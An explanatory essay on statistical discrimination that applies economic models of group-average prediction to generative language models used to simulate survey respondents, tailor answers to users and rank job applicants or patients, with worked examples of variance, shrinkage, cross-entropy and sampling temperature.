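# Statistical discrimination by generative models: how predicting from group averages can harm individuals

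## What statistical discrimination is and how generative models come to do it

Statistical discrimination means treating a person differently because of beliefs about the average or spread of a trait in their group, when information about the person is incomplete. Economists developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain how employers with no ill will toward a group can still treat its members worse. Generative models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, can do much the same when their input contains little about a person beyond the groups they belong to.

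Suppose a health authority wants to know what older residents need from a new clinic. Instead of running a survey, an analyst gives a language model a short description, "woman, 62, rural, secondary education", and asks what this person would want most. The model might answer that she wants transport to appointments, which may suit many women who fit the description. But the answer cannot reflect whether this woman drives, looks after a grandchild or spent thirty years as a nurse, because the description included none of these facts. Another woman with the same four attributes but different needs would get much the same answer.

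*SocioBench* (2025), a test of how well language models reproduce people's answers to sociological surveys, contains a real case of this kind. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model received a description of a 69-year-old retired woman from Lithuania with lower secondary education, and had to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 3, how important she thinks it is always to vote in elections. In the text it generated before answering, the model linked her age and retirement to a stronger sense of civic duty, and mentioned her schooling as a possible reason to doubt it. It also based much of its argument on her having voted in the last general election, which the description recorded. Her vote is evidence about her own conduct, whereas her age and schooling are evidence about her only through what other people of that age and schooling tend to think.

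### The idea in economics

In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) describe a decision-maker who uses an easily observed characteristic, such as race or sex, as a proxy for one that is hard to observe and matters for the outcome. The usual example is an employer guessing at productivity, but the decision-maker could also be an admissions officer, a health care provider or a police officer.

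Taste-based discrimination means treating people worse out of dislike for their group, whatever the decision-maker believes about their abilities. The economist Gary Becker proposed the basic model in 1957. In it, Black and white workers are equally productive, but some employers dislike employing Black workers (Onuchic, 2023, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*).

In principle, better information can distinguish statistical discrimination from discrimination based on dislike. An employer who relies on a group average has a reason to stop after seeing an applicant's trustworthy work sample, but one who dislikes the group does not. In practice, economists find the two hard to tell apart because both can lead to the same applicant being rejected.

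Becker's theory has trouble explaining why discrimination lasts, which made an alternative attractive. Unprejudiced employers should run more profitable firms and, in a competitive market, eventually displace the others. Later models in Becker's tradition address this problem by assuming that job search is slow and uncertain. If some employers refuse Black applicants, those applicants gain less from searching further, so even unprejudiced firms can hire them at lower wages.

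Edmund Phelps came to the statistical account from work on inflation and unemployment, in which he treated the labour market as a place where information about workers and jobs is scarce. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) compares the employer to a traveller choosing where to eat in a strange town. A traveller who makes it a rule to dine outside the hotel discriminates against the hotel. The hotel's food would sometimes have been better, but the rule is still rational if finding out about restaurants takes enough time or money and the traveller believes the hotel to be inferior at least half the time. An employer follows the same sort of rule if he believes that women or Black applicants are on average less qualified or less likely to stay, and finds it too expensive to learn about each applicant. He then uses skin colour or sex as "a proxy for relevant data not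 sampled".

The employer's belief may be wrong. Phelps suggested that it could come from past experience with workers whom firms had hired on worse terms, or from prevailing opinion about how the group's members grow up. Onuchic's survey includes newer models in which the beliefs are inaccurate from the start. The discrimination is therefore called "statistical" because of how group membership enters the decision, even if the statistics are wrong.

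Kenneth Arrow reached the idea independently, but *The Theory of Discrimination* (Arrow 1971, usually cited by its 1973 publication date) explains group differences differently. Phelps assumed that the groups differed in some way and asked how an employer with poor information would respond. Arrow began with groups whose members face the same costs of acquiring skills. If employers expect few skilled workers in one group, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the expectation comes true. Fang and Moro stress that the two papers, which economists often cite together, offer separate explanations of inequality.

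Neither account requires hostility, and neither does the ordinary concept of discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* gives a generic definition under which an act is discriminatory if it disadvantages someone because of a trait that person has. An employer still commits sex discrimination if he fires a woman mainly to keep his workforce fully staffed, because he thinks women of her age are likely to be absent after a pregnancy. The definition doesn't settle whether a given act is wrong, which is a separate moral and legal dispute. Phelps did not claim to know how much discrimination was statistical, but he wrote that it was "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

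### Generative models and demographic profiles

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other material resembling its training data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first stage of training a language model, in which the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum discussion, and has to predict what comes next. To predict the next forum post well, the model has to reproduce how the participants write and argue, so it learns to imitate many kinds of people. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

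The resulting model has a probability distribution over the ways any given text could continue. An image generator likewise has a distribution over possible pictures for a given caption. For the question about voting, a model might assign a probability of 0.1 to "not at all important", 0.3 to the middle answer and 0.6 to "very important" (these numbers are invented). If the software draws answers at random in those proportions, a hundred runs will return "very important" about sixty times. If it always chooses the most likely answer, all hundred runs will return "very important", which makes a hundred respondents look identical even though the model's distribution is the same.

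A demographic profile describes a person to a model as a list of group memberships. The one in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) has fourteen entries, including region, sex, age, education, race, religion, household income and political party. The profile usually sits at the top of the prompt. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) uses a template that lists the respondent's details line by line and continues, "Imagine you are the respondent." The model must then choose exactly one of the permitted answers based on that demographic background and explain the choice.

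Adding a person's profile to a question changes the probability of each answer the model might give. The model's output follows P(answer | question) without the profile and P(answer | question, woman, 62, rural, secondary education) with it. Statisticians call this conditioning. The calculation uses no record of an actual woman of 62, and the probabilities need not match a survey of such women. They depend on the text in which similar descriptions appeared and on any changes made in post-training. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, point out that text from the web seldom records who wrote it. Where a text does name a group, the author may well be an outsider writing about it.

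A model conditioned on a profile is in roughly the same position as Phelps's employer. It has a few group memberships and little else, and it uses a learned association between those memberships and certain answers where the employer uses a belief about the groups. Neither process requires dislike. But some of the people who wrote the training text did dislike the groups they wrote about, and a model can reproduce the results of that dislike as one more statistical regularity. The economists' distinction between discrimination from dislike and discrimination from group averages therefore fits a model less neatly than it fits an employer.

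### Simulating, tailoring and judging

Demographic information reaches generative models in at least three kinds of use, and the people at risk differ from one to the next.

The analyst in the opening example is simulating members of a group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) covers this use in surveys, where a model answers in place of respondents. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) covers a related practice, sociodemographic prompting, in which a model judges things such as how offensive a message is, as an annotator with a given profile would. Models are used this way largely because human participants are expensive. Wang and colleagues distinguish several reasons for putting an identity in the prompt. Some questions only make sense for members of a group, such as what it is like to be a woman in the technology industry. On other topics, such as immigration, identity plausibly affects the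 answer. Raters from different groups may also disagree about whether a message is toxic, and a company testing a product may just want a wider range of reactions. Firms already sell simulated participants for such purposes.

A simulation can harm the members of the group whose views it leaves out, especially those who differ from the typical member. They took no part in the study and will probably never hear of it. It can also harm whoever relies on the result. For example, the health authority may pay for a bus when its patients wanted longer opening hours.

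Tailoring happens when a model adjusts its answer to the person asking. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, a 2026 analysis of occupational bias, examines it by adding "For reference, I'm a/an" and a demographic label to a question, then measuring the reading level of the answer. Another version also states the user's profession, to test whether evidence of expertise changes the label's effect. Here the user bears the risk. A 62-year-old retired nurse who mentions her age and village while asking about two medicines might get a simplified answer that omits the doses she wanted. She sees only one answer, so she has nothing to compare it with. Some adjustment is useful to her, since age can matter for a dose. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry discusses "paternalistic discrimination", in which someone gives a person a benefit because of a trait and without their consent. Simplifying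 an answer when the user hasn't asked for it comes close to this.

Judging people is the use of generative models closest to the original theory. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) studies models that make hiring decisions, and Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, study medical triage. In their example, two patients have similar clinical measurements but different neighbourhoods and insurers, and one of them works in a dusty job. Race can affect how the model ranks them even if the record doesn't mention it, because neighbourhood and insurer can correlate with race. If changing only those three details reverses the ranking, the model must be relying on them. This is not necessarily an error, because a dusty job may help predict the health of someone's lungs. Wu and Xiao therefore ask whether the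 model gives a field too much weight, too little or about the right amount, given how much the field predicts. A patient or applicant whom the model ranks too low is harmed, and usually can't see which field was responsible.

Whether a model should be sensitive to group membership depends on its use. A simulated electorate would be useless if age and religion made no difference to anyone's answers, but in most settings it would be unacceptable for a hiring system to let an applicant's religion affect its rankings.

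### Wrong decisions and false pictures

These uses can cause two kinds of harm. The first is a wrong decision about a particular person, as when the nurse gets the wrong answer or the sicker patient waits. This harm has an identifiable victim, and better information about that person could have prevented it. It can happen even when the beliefs about the group are entirely accurate, because most people in a group differ from its average.

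The other harm is a false picture of a group as uniform, which can arise without any decision about an individual. Wang and colleagues connect it to a long history of one-dimensional portrayals of marginalised groups, and argue that treating "women" as a single type hides, for instance, the differences between Black women and white women. They also worry that prompting by identity can make group differences look inherent and fixed, and that a model answering as a member of a group can sound like an outsider. In one of their examples, a model asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision mentions being unable to see the US-Mexican border, as if such a person's views on immigration would be about their blindness. Philosophers disagree about whether discrimination wrongs only its immediate victim or every member of the victim's group. A false picture is easier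 to describe as a wrong to the whole group, since no single member stands out as its target.

Fixing one harm may not fix the other. If the invented probabilities for the voting question match the real shares of opinion in the group, drawing answers at random in those proportions removes the false uniformity, because about forty of a hundred simulated women now give something other than the most common answer. But the minority answers fall on profiles by chance, so a woman who thinks voting unimportant is no more likely to receive that answer than a woman who votes in every election. Random draws are also less accurate for individuals on average. Always answering "very important" would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent for random draws (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.6²).

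The harms can also reinforce each other. Phelps named prevailing opinion about a group as one source of an employer's beliefs. If simulated surveys and generated images contribute to that opinion, a false picture of the group may lead people to make wrong decisions even if they have never entered a demographic profile into a model.

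## How a group average misjudges individuals

How far a group average misses a person depends on how much of the variation in a trait lies between groups and how much lies among members of the same group. Statisticians measure variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the trait and gives a typical distance from the mean. However one divides people into groups, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

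total variance = variance between group means + average variance within groups

The share of variance explained by group membership, written η² (eta squared), is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if every group has the same mean and 1 if all the variation lies between groups, so that all members of a group have the same value.

### What a group label predicts

In an invented example, two groups of equal size, A and B, each have a bell curve of scores for some skill. The mean is 60 in A and 50 in B, and the standard deviation is 10 in both. The overall mean is 55, so each group's mean is 5 points from it and the variance between groups is 5² = 25. The variance within groups is 10² = 100. The total variance is 125, so η², the share that lies between groups, is 25/125, or 0.20.

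An employer who knows nothing about an applicant does best to guess 55. His typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is √125, or about 11.2 points. If he learns the applicant's group and guesses 60 or 50, the error falls to 10. Knowing the group removes only about a tenth of the error, even though a gap of 10 points would look large on a chart of averages. The groups also overlap a good deal. About 16 per cent of B are more skilled than the average member of A, and a randomly chosen member of B is more skilled than a randomly chosen member of A about 24 per cent of the time.

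Still, for someone who knows only a person's group, guessing the group's mean gives the lowest average squared error. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) includes a proof that no other guess does as well. Any other guess adds the square of its distance from the mean to the average squared error, so guessing 52 for every member of B would raise that group's figure from 100 to 104. The best guess can differ when error is measured another way. For example, an employer who cared only about being exactly right would guess the group's most common answer.

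Predicting the group average for everyone reproduces the gap between groups A and B perfectly but leaves no variation within either group. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, includes a baseline of this kind, which gives every respondent in a demographic category that category's mean, rounded to a permitted answer. Of the baselines, it is the best at reproducing demographic differences and the worst at reproducing the variance of individual respondents' answers.

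### Adding a test score

Employers usually also know something about the individual applicant. In Phelps's model, the employer sees a test score, which is the applicant's true skill plus noise from things like luck, a bad night's sleep or a poorly chosen question. Suppose the noise averages zero, is unrelated to skill and has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The employer has to decide how far to move the guess about the applicant's skill from the group's mean towards the score.

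Write *d* for the distance between the applicant's skill and the group's mean, *u* for the noise and *w* for the weight the employer puts on the score. His guess is then the group mean plus *w*(*d* + *u*), and his error is

*d* − *w*(*d* + *u*) = (1 − *w*)*d* − *wu*

Because *d* and *u* are unrelated and each has a variance of 100, the average squared error is 100(1 − *w*)² + 100*w*². Ignoring the test (*w* = 0) gives 100, and so does taking the score at face value (*w* = 1). The minimum is 50, at *w* = 0.5, which makes the typical error about 7.1 points. The best guess is therefore

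estimate = 0.5 × score + 0.5 × group mean

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give the general version of the formula. The weight on the score is the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variances of skill and noise. They write this weight as γ, and psychologists who design tests call it the test's reliability. The group mean drops out of the formula when the test is perfect (a reliability of 1) and is all that remains when the test is worthless (a reliability of 0). When skill and noise both follow bell curves, as they do here, no more complicated rule predicts skill better.

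Moving an estimate towards the mean in this way is called shrinkage. The same score of 70 becomes an estimate of 65 for a member of A and 60 for a member of B. The estimates differ because of how people in each group come to score 70, not because of a simple penalty for belonging to B. In B, someone with a skill of 60 and ten points of good luck is far more common than someone with a skill of 80 and ten points of bad luck, because hardly anyone in B has a skill of 80. Luck contributes less, on average, to a score of 70 in A, because A's mean is closer to 70.

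The estimate of 60 is an average, and the true skills of B's members who score 70 vary around it with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Roughly 24 per cent of them are at least as skilled as the average member of A with the same score, but their estimate is also 60.

The label matters less once there is a test. An employer who ignored group membership and shrank every score towards the overall mean of 55 would estimate both applicants at about 63. His typical error would be 7.5 points, compared with 7.1 if he used the label. Using the label cuts the error by about 5 per cent, half as much as it did without a test.

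### Who gains and who loses

The average estimate for people at each level of true skill shows who bears the errors. Because noise averages zero, people with a skill of 70 score 70 on average, and their average estimate is half of 70 plus half of their group's mean. The table gives the average estimate for five levels of skill.

| True skill | Average estimate in A | Average error in A | Average estimate in B | Average error in B |
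|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | +10 | 45 | +5 |
| 50 | 55 | +5 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 55 | −5 |
| 70 | 65 | −5 | 60 | −10 |
| 80 | 70 | −10 | 65 | −15 |

In each group the errors average zero, because the employer overrates people below the group's mean by as much as he underrates people above it. But he underrates the most skilled members of B the most. He underrates someone in B with a skill of 80 by 15 points on average, and an equally skilled member of A by 10. At every skill level, his estimate is on average 5 points lower for a member of B than for a member of A. Without the test, the difference would be 10 points, and he would give the person in B with a skill of 80 an estimate of 50.

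The employer could check his estimates against later performance and find nothing wrong, because they are calibrated. In both groups, the people he estimates at 60 have an average skill of 60. But someone in B with a skill of 70 would find that equally skilled members of A are paid more. Heidi Williams's lecture notes *Discrimination: Theory* (2015) describe the result as equal pay for equal expected productivity, but not for equal actual productivity. Disputes over fairness measures also center on whether to compare people with the same estimate or people with the same skill.

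Economists disagree about whether to call this discrimination. Onuchic distinguishes individual-level discrimination, where people with the same score get different estimates because of their group, from group-level discrimination, where equally productive groups get different pay on average. Phelps's model produces individual-level discrimination. Aigner and Cain cared about the group level, and said that his model "does not constitute economic discrimination, statistical or otherwise". Average pay equals average productivity in both groups, at 60 for A and 50 for B. They argued that a law requiring equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against A, because A's members with a score of 70 are more productive on average than B's members with the same score.

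Aigner and Cain compared this with a firm that pays all college graduates a single wage equal to their average productivity. The best graduates lose by this, but graduates as a group do not. Aigner and Cain regarded such errors as inevitable wherever information is imperfect.

Their definition works well for deciding whether a group as a whole receives less than it produces, but it can't settle whether the able member of B has a complaint, because other people's gains cancel her loss in the average. Aigner and Cain saw this difficulty and called it "profoundly disturbing" that Black workers were paid less than equally able white workers. They suggested that the difference in average skill came largely from discrimination in schooling and training, before anyone applied for a job.

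### When the test is less reliable for one group

Groups can also differ in how much a score reveals about their members. Phelps assumed for much of his paper that skill varied more among Black workers, which would make the test more reliable for them. Aigner and Cain found this implausible and pointed to evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted grades less well for Black students than for white ones. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that scores on the same exam are less predictive for poorer students than for richer ones.

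The effect is easier to isolate when the groups are equally skilled. In this version of the example, both have a mean skill of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, but the test noise has a standard deviation of 10 for A and 20 for B. The weight on the score stays at 0.5 for A and falls to 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2 for B. A score of 80 then gives an estimate of 70 in A and 64 in B, while a score of 40 gives 50 in A and 56 in B. B's high scorers get lower estimates than A's members with the same scores, and its low scorers get higher ones, although the average estimate is 60 in both groups.

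The estimates in a group average out to the group's true mean, regardless of the amount of noise. If pay equals the estimate, equally skilled groups therefore earn the same on average. A gap between them requires a rule that makes pay or hiring depend on the estimate in another way, and Aigner and Cain proposed two such rules.

The first is an employer who dislikes risk. The variance in skill that remains after the test is 50 in A and 80 in B, so hiring from B is riskier and he pays its workers less for the same estimated skill. This produces a gap in average pay between equally skilled groups, but Aigner and Cain doubted that it could be large. Big firms can spread the risk over many workers, and less cautious employers would bid up the wages of the underpaid group. Someone could also make money by designing a better test. They thought the pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 per cent between Black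 and white workers with the same schooling were too big to explain this way.

The second rule, a cut-off, can have a very large effect. Suppose the employer hires only applicants whose estimate is at least 70. In each group, 16 per cent are truly that skilled. The estimates for A have a standard deviation of about 7.1, so about 8 per cent of A get in. In B, shrinkage pulls the estimates closer to the mean, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so only about 1.3 per cent get in. The employer hires six times as many people from A, even though he applies the same standard to everybody and has accurate beliefs about both groups.

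With a cut-off of 50 the result reverses, and about 99 per cent of B get in compared with 92 per cent of A. An unreliable test harms a group when places are scarce and helps it when most applicants succeed. Fang and Moro describe a model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch in which, as the number of candidates for each job grows, the probability that members of the better-understood group fill every position approaches one.

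A noisy test may eventually make the groups differ in skill as well. In a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, which Fang and Moro's survey also covers, workers choose how much to invest in their skills before they apply. The reward for investing is proportional to the test's reliability, so with the numbers above, members of B would invest two-fifths as much as members of A.

The disadvantage may not extend to every stage of a selection process. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) models applicants who send a decision-maker signals of differing precision, and finds that groups with noisier signals have lower approval rates and lower average payoffs. But if the decision-maker can choose in advance which group to invite, she prefers the one with noisier signals. A gap at one stage is therefore weak evidence about the whole process.

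### When beliefs about the group are wrong

So far the employer has known each group's true mean and the test's true reliability. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) distinguish this case from one in which the decision-maker acts on false beliefs about a group's average, its spread or the precision of the information about its members.

In the original example, B's mean is 50. If the employer thinks it is 40 and knows only an applicant's group, he underrates members of B by 10 points on average. If he also has test scores, he rates a member of B who scores 70 at 55 instead of 60, and the average member at 45 instead of 50. His errors within B no longer cancel out, so the group as a whole loses even by Aigner and Cain's definition.

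If the employer instead overestimates the noise in B's test scores, believing its standard deviation is 20, he gives each score a weight of 0.2 and estimates 54 for someone who scored 70. His estimates for B still average 50, which is correct, but they are closer together than the evidence warrants. An observer who compared only group averages would miss the error.

Aigner and Cain doubted explanations based on mistakes. They argued that competition should drive out mistaken employers just as it should drive out Becker's prejudiced ones. They found mistakes even less plausible as a cause than prejudice, since a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction in return for the money he loses. Bohren and colleagues answer that many decision-makers get little or no feedback. An employer who seldom hires from a group learns little about how its members would have performed, and learning more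 may cost him money in the short run. Acting on a false belief can even make it true, as in Arrow's account.

Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tried to determine whether the cause was dislike or statistical reasoning, but only seven tested whether decision-makers' beliefs about the groups were accurate. This matters because a common method compares how decision-makers treat two groups with how the groups actually perform and attributes any mismatch to dislike, but a false belief would produce the same mismatch.

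In one experiment, participants acting as workers answered a set of questions. Others, acting as employers, saw twenty profiles listing details such as country, gender, age and favourite films, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. They offered less to Americans than to Indians and less to women than to men. The Americans had done slightly better than the Indians, though the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers would usually conclude that the employers disliked Americans. But when asked about their beliefs, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse than Indians, and this mistake explained most of the gap in offers.

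The researchers then told the employers how each group had actually performed and asked them to make offers to ten more workers. The offers shifted significantly in the direction that corrected the false beliefs. People who use a false belief as cover for dislike would have no reason to change their offers, so the shift suggests that many of these employers had been honestly mistaken. This was a small hiring game with little at stake, and real employers with long-held views may be harder to persuade.

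False beliefs about a group also change how a better test affects its pay. Employers' average estimate for a group lies between its true mean and the mean they believe in, and it moves toward the true mean as the test improves. If employers think B's mean is 40, its average pay is 40 with no test, 45 with the test in the example and 50, its true mean, with a perfect test. For a group that employers overrate, a better test lowers average pay. Escudé and colleagues show that one group can therefore earn less than an equally skilled group even though employers think more highly of the lower-paid group and have better information about its members. They find that better information is certain to narrow the pay gap between equally skilled groups only under stringent conditions, and can otherwise widen it.

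Wu and Xiao simulated the patients in their triage task so they could control how well the group-linked details predicted risk. Each of four language models received eighty example patients with their risk scores and then chose which of two new patients to treat first. The researchers also fitted a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical model, to the same examples. They then replaced a patient's group-linked details with the values that patient would have had in the other group, and measured how much the choices changed.

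When these details predicted nothing about risk, the regression's choices did not change on average, but the language models' probability of choosing the patient changed by 21 to 29 percentage points. When the researchers made the details informative enough to move the regression by 23 points, the size of the language models' change stayed about the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved by 24 points when the evidence supported no change and by 21 points when it supported a 23-point change. The first result suggests that the model came close to the right answer in the second case by coincidence, although the second result alone would look like accurate statistical discrimination.

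### Why good guesses vary less than people

The employer's estimates vary less than the people he is judging, even when all his beliefs are accurate. With only the label, his guesses are 60 and 50, and their standard deviation is 5, while that of true skill is 11.2. With the test as well, it rises to 8.7. The rest of the variation is in things he doesn't know, and a guess cannot vary with something its maker doesn't know. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, make this point about simulated survey respondents, using the split of variance given above in its general form:

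variance of outcomes = variance of best guesses + average variance that remains around them

The last term is zero only if the available information completely determines the outcome. Otherwise, the best guesses vary less than the outcomes.

One can also work out how much narrower they should be. If guesses are calibrated, the leftover error is unrelated to the guess, because otherwise one could improve the guess by adjusting it. The covariance between guess and outcome, a measure of how far they move together, then equals the variance of the guesses. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, which leaves

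correlation between guess and outcome = standard deviation of guesses ÷ standard deviation of outcomes

With only the label, the ratio is 5/11.2, or 0.45. The correlation is also 0.45, which is the square root of η². With the test, the ratio and the correlation are both 0.77.

The rule applies to any set of predictions. If the ratio of their standard deviation to that of the true values is below their correlation with the true values, the predictions understate the differences among people, and if it is above the correlation, they overstate them. An employer who treats test scores as exact measures of skill overstates the differences. Within each group, the scores have 1.41 times the standard deviation of true skill and a correlation with it of only 0.71, so a 10-point difference in scores corresponds on average to a 5-point difference in skill.

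D'Ecclesiis and colleagues gave four language models detailed profiles of people who had taken part in a 2024 survey across the European Union, and had the models answer questions about artificial intelligence as those people. For comparison, they trained conventional statistical models on real answers from other respondents. The best of these, a random forest, had predictions that correlated at 0.52 with people's answers on an index of general attitudes that runs from 1 to 4. By the rule, if those predictions are calibrated, they should have only about half the spread of the real answers. The conventional models matched the average answers closely, and their predictions varied substantially less than people's answers.

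Some of the language models came closer to the real spread, but this did not make them better predictors. Their correlations with the real answers were between 0.37 and 0.40. The published errors and correlations imply that the real answers had a standard deviation of at most about 0.58, so predicting the overall average for every respondent would have produced a typical error no larger than that. GPT-4.1 mini's typical error was 0.60 and Grok 4.1 Fast's was 0.79. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the average is known only after the survey has been run. But it shows that varied predictions can be less accurate than uniform ones if the variation doesn't follow the differences among real people.

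Low spread alone, then, does not prove that a predictor is biased. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, language models that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked to answer new ones as that person would. The twins' answers varied less than the people's, and their average correlation with them was about 0.20. Calibrated guesses with a correlation that weak would have only a fifth of the human spread, so some narrowing is unsurprising. The low correlation is more serious because it means the twins captured little of what distinguished one person from another.

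Drawing each answer at random from the person's group would restore the missing spread but, as with the voting question, would reduce accuracy. If the employer did this with only the label, his typical error would rise from 10 points to 14, and the correlation would fall from 0.45 to 0.20.

A model can also match the overall spread while misrepresenting the variation within and between groups. If it gave 66 to every member of A and 44 to every member of B, its scores would have a standard deviation of 11, almost the same as the true 11.2. But they would show no variation within either group and more than double the true gap between the groups.

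## Why generative models give the typical answer

Anyone who must make one best guess about each person from their group alone will guess the same for everyone in the group. A generative model can instead draw its answers at random, and if its probabilities are right, the answers will vary as the group's do. Flattening, where a model's answers vary less than the group's, therefore needs a further explanation.

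Wang and colleagues attribute typical answers to training, which adjusts a language model to minimise a quantity called cross-entropy. They argue that this rewards the model for producing more likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers. They expect newer models trained in the same way to understate the differences within groups too. Their explanation is wrong as stated, but their finding that models' answers vary less than people's doesn't depend on it.

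### What cross-entropy rewards

Cross-entropy is the average of −log *q* over the training text, where *q* is the probability the model gave to whatever actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.51 if the model gave the actual continuation a probability of 0.6, 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1, and infinite if it gave a probability of 0.

In the invented voting example, the group's answers split 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.90. One that assigns 95, 4 and 1 per cent has a loss of 1.46, because it pays heavily whenever it meets someone from the other 40 per cent. Spreading the probability equally over the three answers costs 1.10. No set of probabilities does better than the group's own shares. For a yes-or-no question, if a share *p* of the group says yes and the model gives "yes" a probability *q*, the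 average loss is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

and this is lowest when *q* = *p*. A perfect model, sampled faithfully, would keep all the variation. The argument of Wang and colleagues would fit a training rule that checked only whether the model's top answer was correct.

Real models are imperfect, but a low loss limits how much more uniform their answers can be than the group's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures uniformity by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. This probability is 0.46 for the voting group and 1 for a model that always gives the same answer. The paper proves that the model's figure and the group's can differ by at most the square root of the model's excess loss, meaning its cross-entropy minus the lowest achievable. The limit is loose, since the model with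 95, 4 and 1 per cent has an excess loss of 0.56, which allows a difference of 0.75, but the actual difference is 0.44. The limit also applies to one prompt at a time, so a model can have a low average loss on web text and still do badly on rare prompts, such as the profile of a retired Lithuanian woman.

Too little training data can make a model's answers too uniform or too varied. Suppose a group is split evenly on some question, and two models trained on different small samples learn splits of 60/40 and 40/60. The splits are right on average, but two answers from the same model match 52 per cent of the time instead of 50. A model that starts with its probability spread over many answers can stay too varied until it has trained on enough examples. Skobelev and colleagues observed both errors when they trained small models on artificial languages.

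They then fine-tuned four language models, training them further on real answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt gave a demographic group and a question. Before this training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did for the typical pairing of question and group. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 per cent of the human figure on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes made the models more repetitive, and one that had started close to the human figure became more than twice as repetitive before it recovered.

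This fine-tuning minimised cross-entropy, so the experiment is strong evidence that cross-entropy doesn't flatten groups by itself. It also suggests that training on answers from members of the group could be a remedy, although this requires a survey first. It doesn't show which stage of training had reduced the variety, because all four models had already been through post-training. The measure also covers only the amount of variety, so a model that swapped the 60 and 10 per cent shares in the voting example would get a perfect score even though its answers were wrong.

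Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, give a different reason for thinking the loss inevitable, which is that human differences are endless, while a model has a finite number of parameters and must treat similar situations alike. This is true, but a wide distribution doesn't take many numbers to describe. The voting question needs only two, since the third share follows from them. A model that can't tell two women apart can still predict the same wide distribution for both.

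### Asking for a single best answer

Variation within a group disappears when a program reports the most common answer for each person instead of drawing one at random. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another would say yes to a proposal. A program that reports each group's most common answer predicts "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second, which turns a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100.

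When 55 per cent of each group gives the most common answer, predicting that answer for everyone is right 55 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 50.5 per cent from drawing answers at random in the true proportions. Predicting the most common answer can also hide a difference between groups. If 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another say yes, the prediction is "yes" for everyone in both groups, and the 30-point difference is lost.

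Predicting the mean avoids this distortion. With "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, the two groups in the first example get 0.55 and 0.45, which preserves the true 10-point gap. But each individual must answer yes or no, and rounding the mean to one of those answers brings back the 100-point gap. The mean can also hide disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group split evenly between 1 and 5 has a mean of 3, which nobody answered, and an analyst who saw only the mean would think the group was moderate.

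The best single answer depends, as it did for the employer, on how one scores errors. For absolute error, it is the median (the middle value). Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues show in *Regression Aware Inference with LLMs* that taking the answer a model generates can be a poor choice for numerical tasks. They instead draw several responses and use them to calculate the answer that would score best.

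Xie and Xie asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans from a long-running survey. When it had only age, race and gender, it gave people with the same characteristics essentially the same figure, near the average. This was reasonable because they had asked for predictions, but it would be a poor way to simulate the 6,041 incomes.

The effect of choosing one best answer can be shown by arithmetic, without an experiment. In practice, a model may or may not treat a request for one answer as a request for the best one, so a hundred separate runs could still produce suitably varied answers. It is safer to ask what share of the group would give each answer, or to read the model's probabilities directly where the software allows it.

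### Temperature and other sampling settings

Even when the software draws answers at random, it often changes the odds first. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature, then converts them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, or about 84 and 16 per cent after rescaling. At a temperature of 0, the software always chooses the most likely token.

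Lower temperatures also widen gaps between groups. The table shows the effect on the two groups in the earlier example if the model's probabilities match their true proportions.

| Temperature | "Yes" in the first group | "Yes" in the second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

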